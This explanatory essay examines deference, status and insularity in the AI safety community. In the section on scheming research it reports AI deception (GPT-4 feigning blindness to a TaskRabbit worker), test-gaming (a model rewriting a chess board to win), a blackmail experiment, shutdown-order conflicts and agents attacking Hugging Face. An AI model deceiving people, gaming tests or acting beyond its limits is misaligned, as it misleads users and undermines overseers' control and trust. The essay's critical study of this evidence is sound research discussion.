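In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its peers on most common tests. Some readers were dismayed because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier by releasing AI more capable than anything its competitors had already released. In *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, a LessWrong thread, and in later discussions, people tried to work out where this idea had come from. Most accounts led back to private conversations, several of them with Dario Amodei.

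| Who | What they understood | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor | Anthropic had a policy or commitment not to meaningfully advance the frontier | His impression from Amodei |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones | A conversation with Amodei in October 2022 |
| Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which also invested | The same as Moskovitz | A critic of Anthropic reported this in 2025 |
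| Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023 | Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, but had made no commitment | Regular talks with senior staff before he joined |
| An unnamed Anthropic employee | The idea was widespread in 2022 | A LessWrong member reported this, and Hubinger disputes the description |

Anthropic's public statements are less definite. Amodei said in a podcast interview that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. In 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun releasing it once the gap to the best public models was smaller. Both statements fit what Gwern heard, but neither is a promise about future models. One of Anthropic's critics in the thread acknowledged that, as far as they knew, the company had never publicly said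 it would stay behind the frontier.

In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", which seemed to contradict what Amodei had reportedly told Moskovitz. One commenter thought that if Amodei really had said both, he must have lied either to investors or to Moskovitz. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can stay ahead of most rivals without releasing its best model. It could hold back improvements and release them only if a new competitor appeared. The commenter found it hard to believe that investors would pay billions for this. Gwern replied that another startup had raised tens of billions after telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

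Members also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had broken the supposed promise. A newer version of GPT-4 scored higher on every test with results for both models, so Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier. But critics say that Anthropic's later models clearly did advance it, by the company's own description.

Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, thought the rumour was an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it. Before the release he had heard it only once, from someone outside the company. Other employees told a LessWrong member that staying behind the frontier may have been the strategy in practice for a while but was never an explicit commitment.

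Repetition could explain why so many people believed in a promise, but it can't explain what Moskovitz and Gwern say they understood from Amodei himself. Their accounts are not fully independent, since Gwern spoke up after learning what Moskovitz had said, which may have affected how Gwern remembered the conversation. Still, they make it likely that Amodei described holding back releases as Anthropic's policy in 2022, though they don't show that he promised to keep that policy. Hubinger's experience is compatible with this because he had different conversations.

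Companies may reasonably change a policy, and one commenter guessed that Anthropic did so after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and competition increased. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures rather than to competitors' releases. Gwern concluded that he should have read the policy more carefully. Another reader complained that Anthropic never told people an earlier position had changed, and had meanwhile gained support from those who believed in that position.

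Some people in the field hold that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever your intention. By this standard, Anthropic's leaders would be at fault if they knew about the misunderstanding and didn't correct it, even if they had promised nothing. If they didn't know, the fault is at most poor communication. Hubinger's account shows that a well-connected person could be almost unaware of the rumour, but it doesn't show what the leaders knew.

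One LessWrong member thought the practical question was how to interpret Amodei's next reassurance, and that it mattered little whether he had been misunderstood, had changed his mind or had been deliberately vague. Another suggested that anyone who supports a company because of such a reassurance should first restate it in its weakest form. For example, "they feel at the moment that it would be good not to push the frontier" is a much worse reason to take a job than "they have committed not to".

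### Why accusations are hard to check

Accusations of dishonesty are often unverifiable themselves. Conjecture's critics were anonymous, and so were their most important sources. The employee who said the frontier idea was widespread didn't want their exact words quoted publicly. Someone who saw Moskovitz's statement before it came down says it is no longer online, so later readers depend on people who copied or remember it.

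Accusers often have good reason to stay anonymous, because they may need a job or a grant from the person they accuse or from that person's friends. But anonymity also protects people who exaggerate, because nobody can hold a bad accusation against them later. Readers can ask the same questions about an accuser as they would about anyone else, such as whether the accuser saw the event and what they gain if others believe them.

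People can stay quiet out of friendship, even when nobody threatens them. One LessWrong member raised Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees at a social event. They agreed it was strange, and the conversation turned to other things. The member later regretted dropping the subject.

In November 2025, a long critique called Anthropic untrustworthy. Richard Ngo objected that the word was too vague to test. He wanted critics to name a standard of behaviour and show how the company had fallen short of it, and to consider that leaders sometimes change their minds. The critic replied that separate facts can together justify a simple verdict, and asked which statements were unfair. Ngo's approach is useful because it lets a reader agree that a company broke one promise without deciding whether it is generally dishonest. Even people who discuss accusations openly are seldom neutral,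 and Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people the same critic had attacked before.

Suspicion can also make evidence useless. If people dismiss every denial because a liar would say the same thing, an honest organisation has no way to clear itself. One commenter warned that this leads to false conspiracy theories.

### What follows an accusation

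Researchers often correct specific errors when someone points them out. Leahy admitted the faults in his GPT-2 work, and the critics of Conjecture edited their post. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had barred departing staff from criticising the company, and it also dropped that practice after people objected publicly in 2024. A co-founder said the wording had been ambiguous. The critic who wrote the 2025 post disputes this, citing former employees who say it was explicit.

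Disputes about vague or private assurances seldom reach a clear outcome. After the 2025 critique, people were still asking Anthropic to state publicly what it had committed to in its early years. One person offered to bet that the story was not an innocent misunderstanding, but the two sides would first have had to agree on how to settle the bet.

Penalties are mostly informal. Gwern said he would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while, though he doubted it needed them. Conjecture's critics urged funders to withhold money until the company improved its governance, but the main effective altruist funders had already mostly declined to fund it. A criminal court imposed a far heavier penalty on Bankman-Fried.

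Davies thought companies that never check old forecasts against results have themselves to blame for bad forecasts. Researchers could check private assurances in a similar way, with little effort. Someone who hears one can write to the speaker the same day: "I understood you to say that you will not release a model better than your competitors' best. Is that a commitment, or your current plan?" If the speaker confirms the commitment, both have a dated record of it. If the speaker says it was only a plan, the listener finds out before taking the job or giving the money.

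## Whom do members defer to, and how much does status decide?

People who can't question the source of a claim often believe whoever they think knows most about the subject. In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a question about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They could name a first, second and third choice. They could also name themselves, which meant relying on their independent impression.

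Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had a median date of around 2050, at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next. Respondents named each of these four roughly twice as often as anyone below them. The results hardly changed when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

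The organisers also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who deferred to all three therefore had fewer than three independent sources.

Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 participants were probably more interested in the subject than most members. They gave names without saying why or how much weight they put on each. What counts as an independent impression is also unclear, since nobody can say how long you must study someone else's argument before the conclusion becomes your own.

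Some respondents may have claimed more independence than they had, because people in the field admire those who work things out for themselves. One member couldn't remember whether they had named themselves but thought it likely. Looking back, they thought they had actually been confused, had some disagreements with other people's methods, and had picked up beliefs from the people around them. Even when they seemed to have a view of their own, it owed a lot to Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five or seven years.

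Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so its results describe only 2022. Kokotajlo might well rank higher today, because *AI 2027* made him much better known.

### How careful people can all be wrong together

The forum post that invited people to take the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), attributed the survey to a suspicion that members were treating one another's timelines as independent impressions when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so people.

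In 2018, a commenter tried to trace one such belief. More than a dozen people had said that AI would very soon reach a certain level, and when the commenter asked why, they answered that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter found a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people's agreement had added little or no evidence beyond his opinion.

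This is a deference cascade, a chain in which people copy earlier opinions. Economists study a simple version, which The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) describes as a classroom game. An experimenter puts three marbles in an urn, with equal odds of two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Students take turns to draw a marble, look at it, put it back and guess aloud which colour is in the majority. Each draw has a two-in-three chance of being the majority colour. Students hear all the earlier guesses but see only the marble they draw themselves.

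1. The first student announces the colour of his or her own marble.
2. If the second student draws the other colour, the evidence is tied. Suppose that undecided students go with their own marble. Each of the first two guesses then reveals a marble.
3. If both said blue, the third student should say blue even after drawing red, because two blue marbles outweigh one red.
4. The fourth student therefore learns nothing from the third guess and is in exactly the same position. So is everyone after that, and they all say blue.

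Suppose the urn is mostly red. The chance that the first two students both draw red is 4/9, and the chance that they both draw blue is 1/9. Otherwise their draws cancel out, and the third student is in the same position as the first. A correct herd is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. After ten students, the chance that a herd has formed is about 98 per cent, and adding a thousand more students would not make it more accurate.

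| How the group decides | Chance that it ends up wrong |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| In turn, and undecided people follow their own evidence | 20% |
| In turn, and undecided people toss a coin | 29% |
| In turn, starting with someone who is right 70% of the time | 30% |
| Majority of 5 private guesses | 21% |
| Majority of 101 private guesses | Under 0.1% |

A herd of any size is about as reliable as five people who have not spoken to one another. Each student sensibly gives the answer most likely to be right, but that answer hides which marble they drew, which would have helped everyone later in the queue.

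The coin-toss figure comes from a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021). The figure is worse because the second student sometimes agrees with the first despite having drawn the other colour, and the third student can't tell when this has happened. A little stubbornness therefore helps, and the review describes a model in which people who slightly overrate their own evidence improve the decisions of those who follow them.

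The 30 per cent figure matters more for a field with famous members. Suppose the first speaker is right 70 per cent of the time and everyone else 67 per cent. Everyone else should then follow the first speaker, whatever their own evidence suggests, so the group's judgement rests on one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like this first speaker fashion leaders. One remedy is for fashion leaders to speak last. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do something similar. An AI safety team could easily copy this by asking its most junior member first.

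Real people don't follow the model exactly. In laboratory games with 40 players, a herd formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 runs, because some players kept breaking away. AI researchers also usually give a date or a probability instead of a yes or no. In theory this prevents cascades, because each person's evidence can shift their answer slightly, and people who hear the answer later can work out what that evidence was. But they can do this only if they know what the speaker believed before seeing the evidence, which a date or probability alone seldom reveals.

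In the model, herds are also fragile. If fifty students have said blue, a clever listener knows that the evidence is still only two blue marbles, which makes blue 80 per cent likely. If someone then shows everyone a red marble, the chance falls to 67 per cent, and the next student to draw red can reasonably guess red. But a listener who mistakes the fifty guesses for fifty marbles will be almost certain of blue, and the red marble will barely change their mind. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* describes this second kind of listener, which I suspect is more common.

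### Saying whom you follow

As a remedy, the post proposed that people say where their timelines come from. Someone might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, or that they just defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it the most. They might also admit that they have no view and don't know whom to believe.

In the marble game, the third student could say, "Blue, but only because of the first two." The fourth would then know not to count this guess, and would stay at 80 per cent instead of becoming surer. But the group still wouldn't learn what the third student drew. The third student would help more by saying, "Blue, because of the first two, though my own marble was red." If every student did this, the group would know the colour of every marble drawn, and the chance of a lasting mistake would shrink towards zero.

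Suppose ten colleagues say AGI will probably arrive by 2040. If seven add that they took the date from Cotra's report, two that they took it from Christiano, and one that they worked it out alone, a listener has at most three sources to assess instead of ten.

Some people don't realize they are deferring to someone. A commenter on the post pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AGI is a certain number of years away, hearers may believe the reasons persuaded them when they have actually deferred to the speaker and use the reasons to justify it. The speaker may also have left out reasons for the opposite view. A rough test is to ask whether you would have found the same argument convincing in a post by a stranger.

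Others won't say whom they defer to. The commenter who traced the 2018 belief had spent much of the year before the survey asking people this, and seldom got an answer. Another commenter thought that some members also move away from the views of critics they don't respect. If Gary Marcus, for example, says that current methods can't lead to AGI, they may become more confident that AGI is near. This is a mistake unless the critic is wrong more often than chance.

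### Status in the forums' tools

On the field's main websites, members with a good reputation have more say in what others read. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the points an author collects make up their karma. Members with more karma have stronger votes. On LessWrong, according to a guide by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. Members can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down.

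| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Above 100 karma, a member needs about ten times as much karma to add three or four points to their strong vote, which stops a few prolific writers from outvoting everyone else. Even so, one strong vote from a member with 10,000 karma can cancel the strong votes of nine newcomers.

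A developer of LessWrong thought that weighted voting had helped more than anything else they had worked on there. They said that on most websites, the crowd of new users who turn up whenever something gets popular decides the score. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post about the similar system on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that a fairly small group can decide which threads everyone sees, and that this makes groupthink worse. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, and thought this was far too much.

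Both may be right. Karma records what earlier readers liked and gives the writers they liked more say over what later readers see, so it preserves whatever good judgement or shared mistakes those earlier readers had.

The Alignment Forum relies on reputation more directly. According to its visitor guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had 50 to 100 members in August 2021. They could publish without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The forum was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited by a person's work.

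One researcher applied three times to join the Alignment Forum and got an answer only through a personal connection. In the discussion of the post that followed, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the researcher warned that a forum so dependent on trust might look like an "old boys' club". A member of the team that runs the forum apologised for the confusion and explained that members were more like curators than authors. Almost every researcher the team consulted when setting up the forum had refused to take part in an open one. Outsiders could still write on LessWrong, and someone would usually promote a good comment to the forum within a day. The researcher replied that this left outsiders waiting and hoping, and that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier.

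The team had good reasons for a high standard, but in its reply it didn't tell outsiders what the standard was. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly. The forum promises them a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects a post, which answers part of the complaint.

### Do votes follow names?

Many members think that famous authors get more votes for the same quality of work. In *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, one member recalled seeing fine but not great posts by influential people get far more votes within hours than similar posts by unknown authors, though the member had no specific examples to hand. Some readers use a tool called the anti-kibitzer to hide names on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

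A finding that well-known authors get more votes would not show that their status won the votes, because they may have become well known by writing better posts. *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* suggests a fairer test. The site would hide all authors' names for some weeks, let people vote, and compare each author's scores with their usual ones. If the famous authors' scores fell, their names had probably been helping them. Nobody seems to have tried this. The test would be imperfect, since regular readers can recognise some authors by their style, but it would be easy to run.

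Votes may also follow earlier votes. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* argues that readers who see a score or a reaction first are no longer judging the comment by itself, and proposes hiding both for the first hour. The author suspected that one of their own comments had received too much agreement for this reason. There is little evidence from LessWrong itself. In 2012 a user noticed that popular articles often had a first comment beginning with "upvoted", but a later analysis was inconclusive about whether such early reactions changed a score.

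### One paper under two names

Researchers outside AI safety have tested how an author's status affects reviews of their work, an experiment that the forums lack. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name on it, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

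The clearest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, because a name in the invitation could affect who agreed to take part.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

All the reviewers read the same text, but those who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues suspect that reviewers assumed a paper by such a distinguished author must be good. They doubt that reviewers were doing a friend a favour, because few of them can have known Smith, and he would not have learned who they were.

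This was one paper in one field, and few authors are as eminent as a Nobel laureate, so the effect of an ordinary reputation is probably smaller. Other studies have found less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak evidence of such bias in reviews of abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are scarce, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. But Huber's reviewers had the whole argument in front of them, and the name still made a large difference. Someone judging a claim that comes without an argument has much less to weigh against the name.

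Confidence can mislead listeners in a similar way. Suppose a researcher says she is 95 per cent sure of a prediction, and you think she is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be overconfident and right only 60 per cent of the time. If the prediction fails, the probability that she is overconfident rises to 89 per cent, because an overconfident person is eight times as likely to be wrong (40 per cent against 5). If it comes true, the probability that she is well calibrated rises to only 61 per cent. A single exposed mistake therefore lowers an overconfident person's credibility far more than a success raises it. But a forecast about the 2040s can't fail for many years, and until then people may keep listening to whoever sounds surest.

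### Why status is still worth something

Smith's name was useful evidence for the reviewers, because his earlier work had usually been good. But an editor already knows this. If three reviewers each raise their verdict because of the name, and the editor then does the same, they have counted his reputation four times. If the reviewers judged only the text, the editor could count his reputation once. AI safety researchers can also avoid overcounting by reading a draft without the author's name, writing down what they think of it, and only then taking into account who wrote it.

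Status also helps newcomers, who can't read thousands of posts and have to start somewhere. A long record of work that careful readers admired is a better guide than chance. In a forum debate about deference, one participant thought that effective altruists often deferred too little. Some of them criticised long-standing practices without wondering whether experienced people had already considered the same objection. Another replied that experienced people had advised against several new organisations that went on to do very well. (One of the two examples was FTX, so that advice may have been better than it looked at the time.)

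A third participant thought the right amount of deference depended on a person's job. A grantmaker needs accurate beliefs and should borrow them from anyone who has them. Someone looking for new ideas should avoid believing what everyone else does, because an unsolved problem may need an approach others have missed. Someone whose forecasts other people rely on should often report an independent impression, so that errors don't spread.

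This is a sensible division, but people tend to defer to those with money and influence, and a grantmaker is a poor source for beliefs taken from others, even well-chosen ones. An applicant who adopts a funder's timelines may be getting Cotra's at third hand. The applicant would do better to ask the funder where the timelines came from and read the original.

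## What goes wrong when a community mainly trusts its own members?

A funder's AI timelines often come from someone who shares the funder's friends, websites and donors. Critics say that much of AI safety works this way, and that its members accept one another's claims too easily.

### How closed is the field?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, examined the field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where the community both attracts people and produces claims: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

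Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's recruiting and research support each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums. By then, one community has supplied the student's career plan, reading list and evidence. Prizes can have a similar effect. If members set the question, write the entries and pick the winner, the winning essay shows what members find persuasive.

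Members also go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations. A politician who hears the same warning from all three may think three institutions reached it separately.

The study explains how a mistaken belief could spread, but it doesn't compare AI safety with any other field. Physicists also train, hire and give prizes to one another. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, it drew three short comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, offers a better reply to the claim that AI safety researchers form one coherent community. The interviewer asked the experts not to defer to others, and they were more divided than an outsider might expect. But people who disagree about conclusions can still share premises that none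 of them has tested.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The share of links between authors in the same camp, called homophily, was 83.1 per cent. If two camps of equal size chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50 per cent.

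Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two camps. A chain of co-authors usually links any safety researcher to any ethics researcher, and 58 per cent of the shortest chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. They conclude that contact between the camps is fragile and depends on a small elite. But they also repeated the measurements after randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors.

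| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Chains through the top 1%, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first three rows hardly change, so most of the fragility comes from a few very prolific authors and would appear however one divided the network. The last row is better evidence of a gap between safety and ethics, though the gap is modest. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both subjects.

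This study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about AI safety happens. Everyone in it had sent work to outside referees, so it probably misses the most closed part of the field. It also measures the field's distance only from AI ethics, not from everyone else.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, a newer study with similar findings, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated less across disciplines and tended to see less value in research on human subjects. Most participants were recruited through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so those who avoid such events may be even more divided.

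Transformer reported that funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, which co-authorship records and surveys don't show. It also reported that some people in effective altruist circles and the rationalist community around LessWrong live with, date and socialise online with only one another. Paul Christiano, for instance, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known funder. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such ties in good faith. Marriages between colleagues are also common in academia, where the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place is called the "two-body problem". Good faith protects against favouritism, but it doesn't stop two people who learned the subject from the same friends from missing the same mistake.

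### How mistakes survive

A doctoral student in AI safety described how a claim can become accepted without anyone testing it. Somebody posts an intuitive argument, and readers agree that it is worth looking into. Others hear this so often that they come to think the claim is fairly plausible, and then people start projects that assume it is true. This differs from a deference cascade, in which at least the first person believes the claim, because everyone at the start may have thought it was only interesting.

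The student's example was the belief that a very advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. The student thought this was false and knew of no peer-reviewed paper or academic book that defended it.

Ordinary academic fields make this mistake too. Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI, whose researchers built tools on the assumption that people work better with a system that gives explanations. People who ran a different kind of study corrected this assumption by testing it on users. They found that explanations could make users rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

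Employers may hire people they know instead of vetting strangers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier", because he would have to vet a stranger. Suppose ten acquaintances and a hundred strangers apply for a job, and half of the acquaintances and a tenth of the strangers would do it well. A busy employer will find more good candidates per interview among the acquaintances, but one who interviews only them will miss ten of the 15 good candidates. Those ten are also more likely to know methods that the team doesn't. Later employers may then take the job as proof that the person hired was vetted.

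Outside critics have trouble being heard. Someone who isn't a member of the Alignment Forum, for example, can post criticism there only if members or moderators let it in. The doctoral student argued that comments on the field's websites are no substitute for peer review, because a commenter can't stop an author from publishing. If the commenter and the author are still arguing after six replies, the post stays up and hardly anyone reads the argument.

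Many insiders say that outside reviewers wouldn't understand their work. One student had a good counterexample, because a venue run by AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, had accepted the student's paper arguing that human extinction from advanced AI was likely under certain conditions.

Some AI safety researchers and some AI ethics researchers dislike each other. Some ethics researchers say that fear of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Members of the safety community who disagree with these critics about priorities may then ignore them about evidence too. David Krueger, an AI professor who works on alignment, wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people know least and are most confident.

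**Researchers reinvent known methods under new names.** Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a neural network's internal computations. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers trained by the safety community ignore the main academic conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained more lightly that academics had joined in because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Reinvention duplicates effort, but the bigger problem may be that people who rediscover a method also have to rediscover its faults, which earlier users may have written about years ago.

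### Talking apes and scheming machines

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs in her first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and admirers took this as evidence that an ape could combine words into new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funders withdrew after he published these findings.

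*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes similar conditions in research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers don't want. It points out that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit community that thinks AGI may arrive soon. People who sincerely worry about AI may also be inclined to see what they fear in an ambiguous result.

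They object to the evidence on four grounds.

1. Much of it is anecdotal. In a famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.
2. Many studies lack hypotheses and proper control conditions. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions.
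3. The theory is unclear. A model told to reach its goal at all costs, and then to shut down, has to disobey one of the orders. A model told to recommend one dessert but informed that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.
4. The language goes beyond the results. One paper says over and over that a model was "pretending", although its authors hadn't established that the model had an identity of its own to pretend with.

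As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review. In one of the better studies, one company's model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this result and objected only that the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves. They also praised the paper about pretending for its control condition.

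A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. They agreed that a study of how often models misbehave is almost worthless without controls, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to. But a single case is enough when a test only checks whether a model ever breaks its rules. The researcher also said that the team behind a well-known blackmail experiment had prominently stated that its scenario was unrealistic, but the critics had written as though they found this admission in an appendix.

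The researcher made no concessions about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, about whom we learn little from the villains they play. The researcher replied that people mostly deal with one particular role, the helpful assistant, so they need to know what that character wants. Another commenter added that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, since to deceive someone is to make them believe what you think is false. This is a good point about the definition, but it doesn't establish whether a given model has the belief, and the commenter admitted that this is hard to test.

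Summerfield and colleagues also expected some readers to argue that scheming would be dangerous enough to justify accepting weaker evidence for it. They answered that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone judges the evidence. That is right about belief, but someone who thinks scheming is only 10 per cent likely can still sensibly take precautions against it without raising that estimate.

Later events have made the worry harder to dismiss. Common Dreams reported on a study that collected nearly 700 incidents of apparent scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, mostly from ordinary users' social media posts. These are also anecdotes, and their number may have grown partly because more people were using AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence, because the target was a real company rather than an imaginary one. It shows that agents can cause harm outside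 the limits of a test, but not that they have lasting goals of their own. The insiders were right to look for this behaviour early, but some of their experiments were still poor evidence for it.

### When trust centred on one person's insight

Trust has done far more personal harm in a few small groups on the edges of the rationalist community. In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in that community, counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have harmed nobody. The most notorious, known as the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths, and several people associated with it have pleaded not guilty to criminal charges.

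The case of Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, bears more directly on unverifiable claims. Its members hoped to improve the world, partly through new theories of psychology that they tried on themselves. In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote publicly that members examined one another's minds in long sessions, and that the people leading the sessions could also have power over a member's position. She said some members came to fear "demons" that could pass between minds, and that she had symptoms of trauma after she left. Anders apologised publicly, and another former member wrote a long defence of the group as a sincere attempt at something difficult.

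Members couldn't easily check someone's claim about what they had found in another person's mind. If the person making the claim had more training in the method, anyone who doubted them could seem unskilled or in need of another session. Brennan blames the harm partly on isolation, since people who live and work together have few outsiders to tell them an idea is absurd.

These cases are far from typical. The groups were tiny, Leverage was not mainly an AI safety organisation, and people who suffered have more reason to publish than people who were content. Brennan thinks the wider community functions well. Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor to write one about MIRI, but hers, which is disputed, mostly describes secrecy and pressure.

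### The case for staying close

Insiders saw that AI might become very powerful when most academics still dismissed the subject. According to Transformer, the field worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Anyone who trusted only peer-reviewed work in those years would have read little about the danger. This is a good reason to listen to insiders about a new idea, but it doesn't make their later experiments sound. Similarly, the Gardners could be right that apes deserved study and still be wrong about what Washoe had said.

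Peer review takes months and works less well than its defenders suggest. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now have ChatGPT do their reviews that one big machine-learning conference has condemned the practice. Outside publications face pressure too. An academic referee with a grant from an AI company may have as much reason to be polite as a colleague who shares a flat with the researcher. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power that included Ahmed's study. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science.

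Another reason to keep a circle small is that some results include dangerous details. If each person who hears a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent with ten people and 64 per cent with fifty. But a small circle can still include outsiders. A team that allows ten people to see a result could reserve two of the places for specialists who have never worked with the team and expect the result to be wrong.

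### Is trust the problem, or the missing check?

The physicists in Hardwig's example had to trust one another, but this did little harm because other groups of physicists could test their result. AI safety has fewer such tests, and none of the papers in Navaie's pilot cited one.

An outside reader could have caught most of the faults in the scheming papers, for example by asking for the missing control condition before the claims reached newspapers. The researchers would not have had to stop sharing houses and offices. Similarly, one reader who knew the older literature could have named the earlier paper when a method was being reinvented. The critique of the scheming research suggests that such a reader can come from a nearby part of the field. Summerfield and colleagues work on AI risk themselves and said they took it seriously, which probably made it easier for the people they criticised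 to agree with them.

Curzi described a different problem. A referee might have rejected Leverage's psychology, but would not have stopped a supervisor from using what an employee had confided. The trust itself was dangerous, because members depended on the same few people for work, friendship and judgments about their own sanity. The remedies are also different. An organisation can forbid managers to act as therapists, and members can keep friends and job prospects outside the group so that they risk less by disagreeing.

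Hiring acquaintances and sharing funders are also partly problems of trust. An outside reviewer helps less if their next grant will come from the same donor that funds the community.

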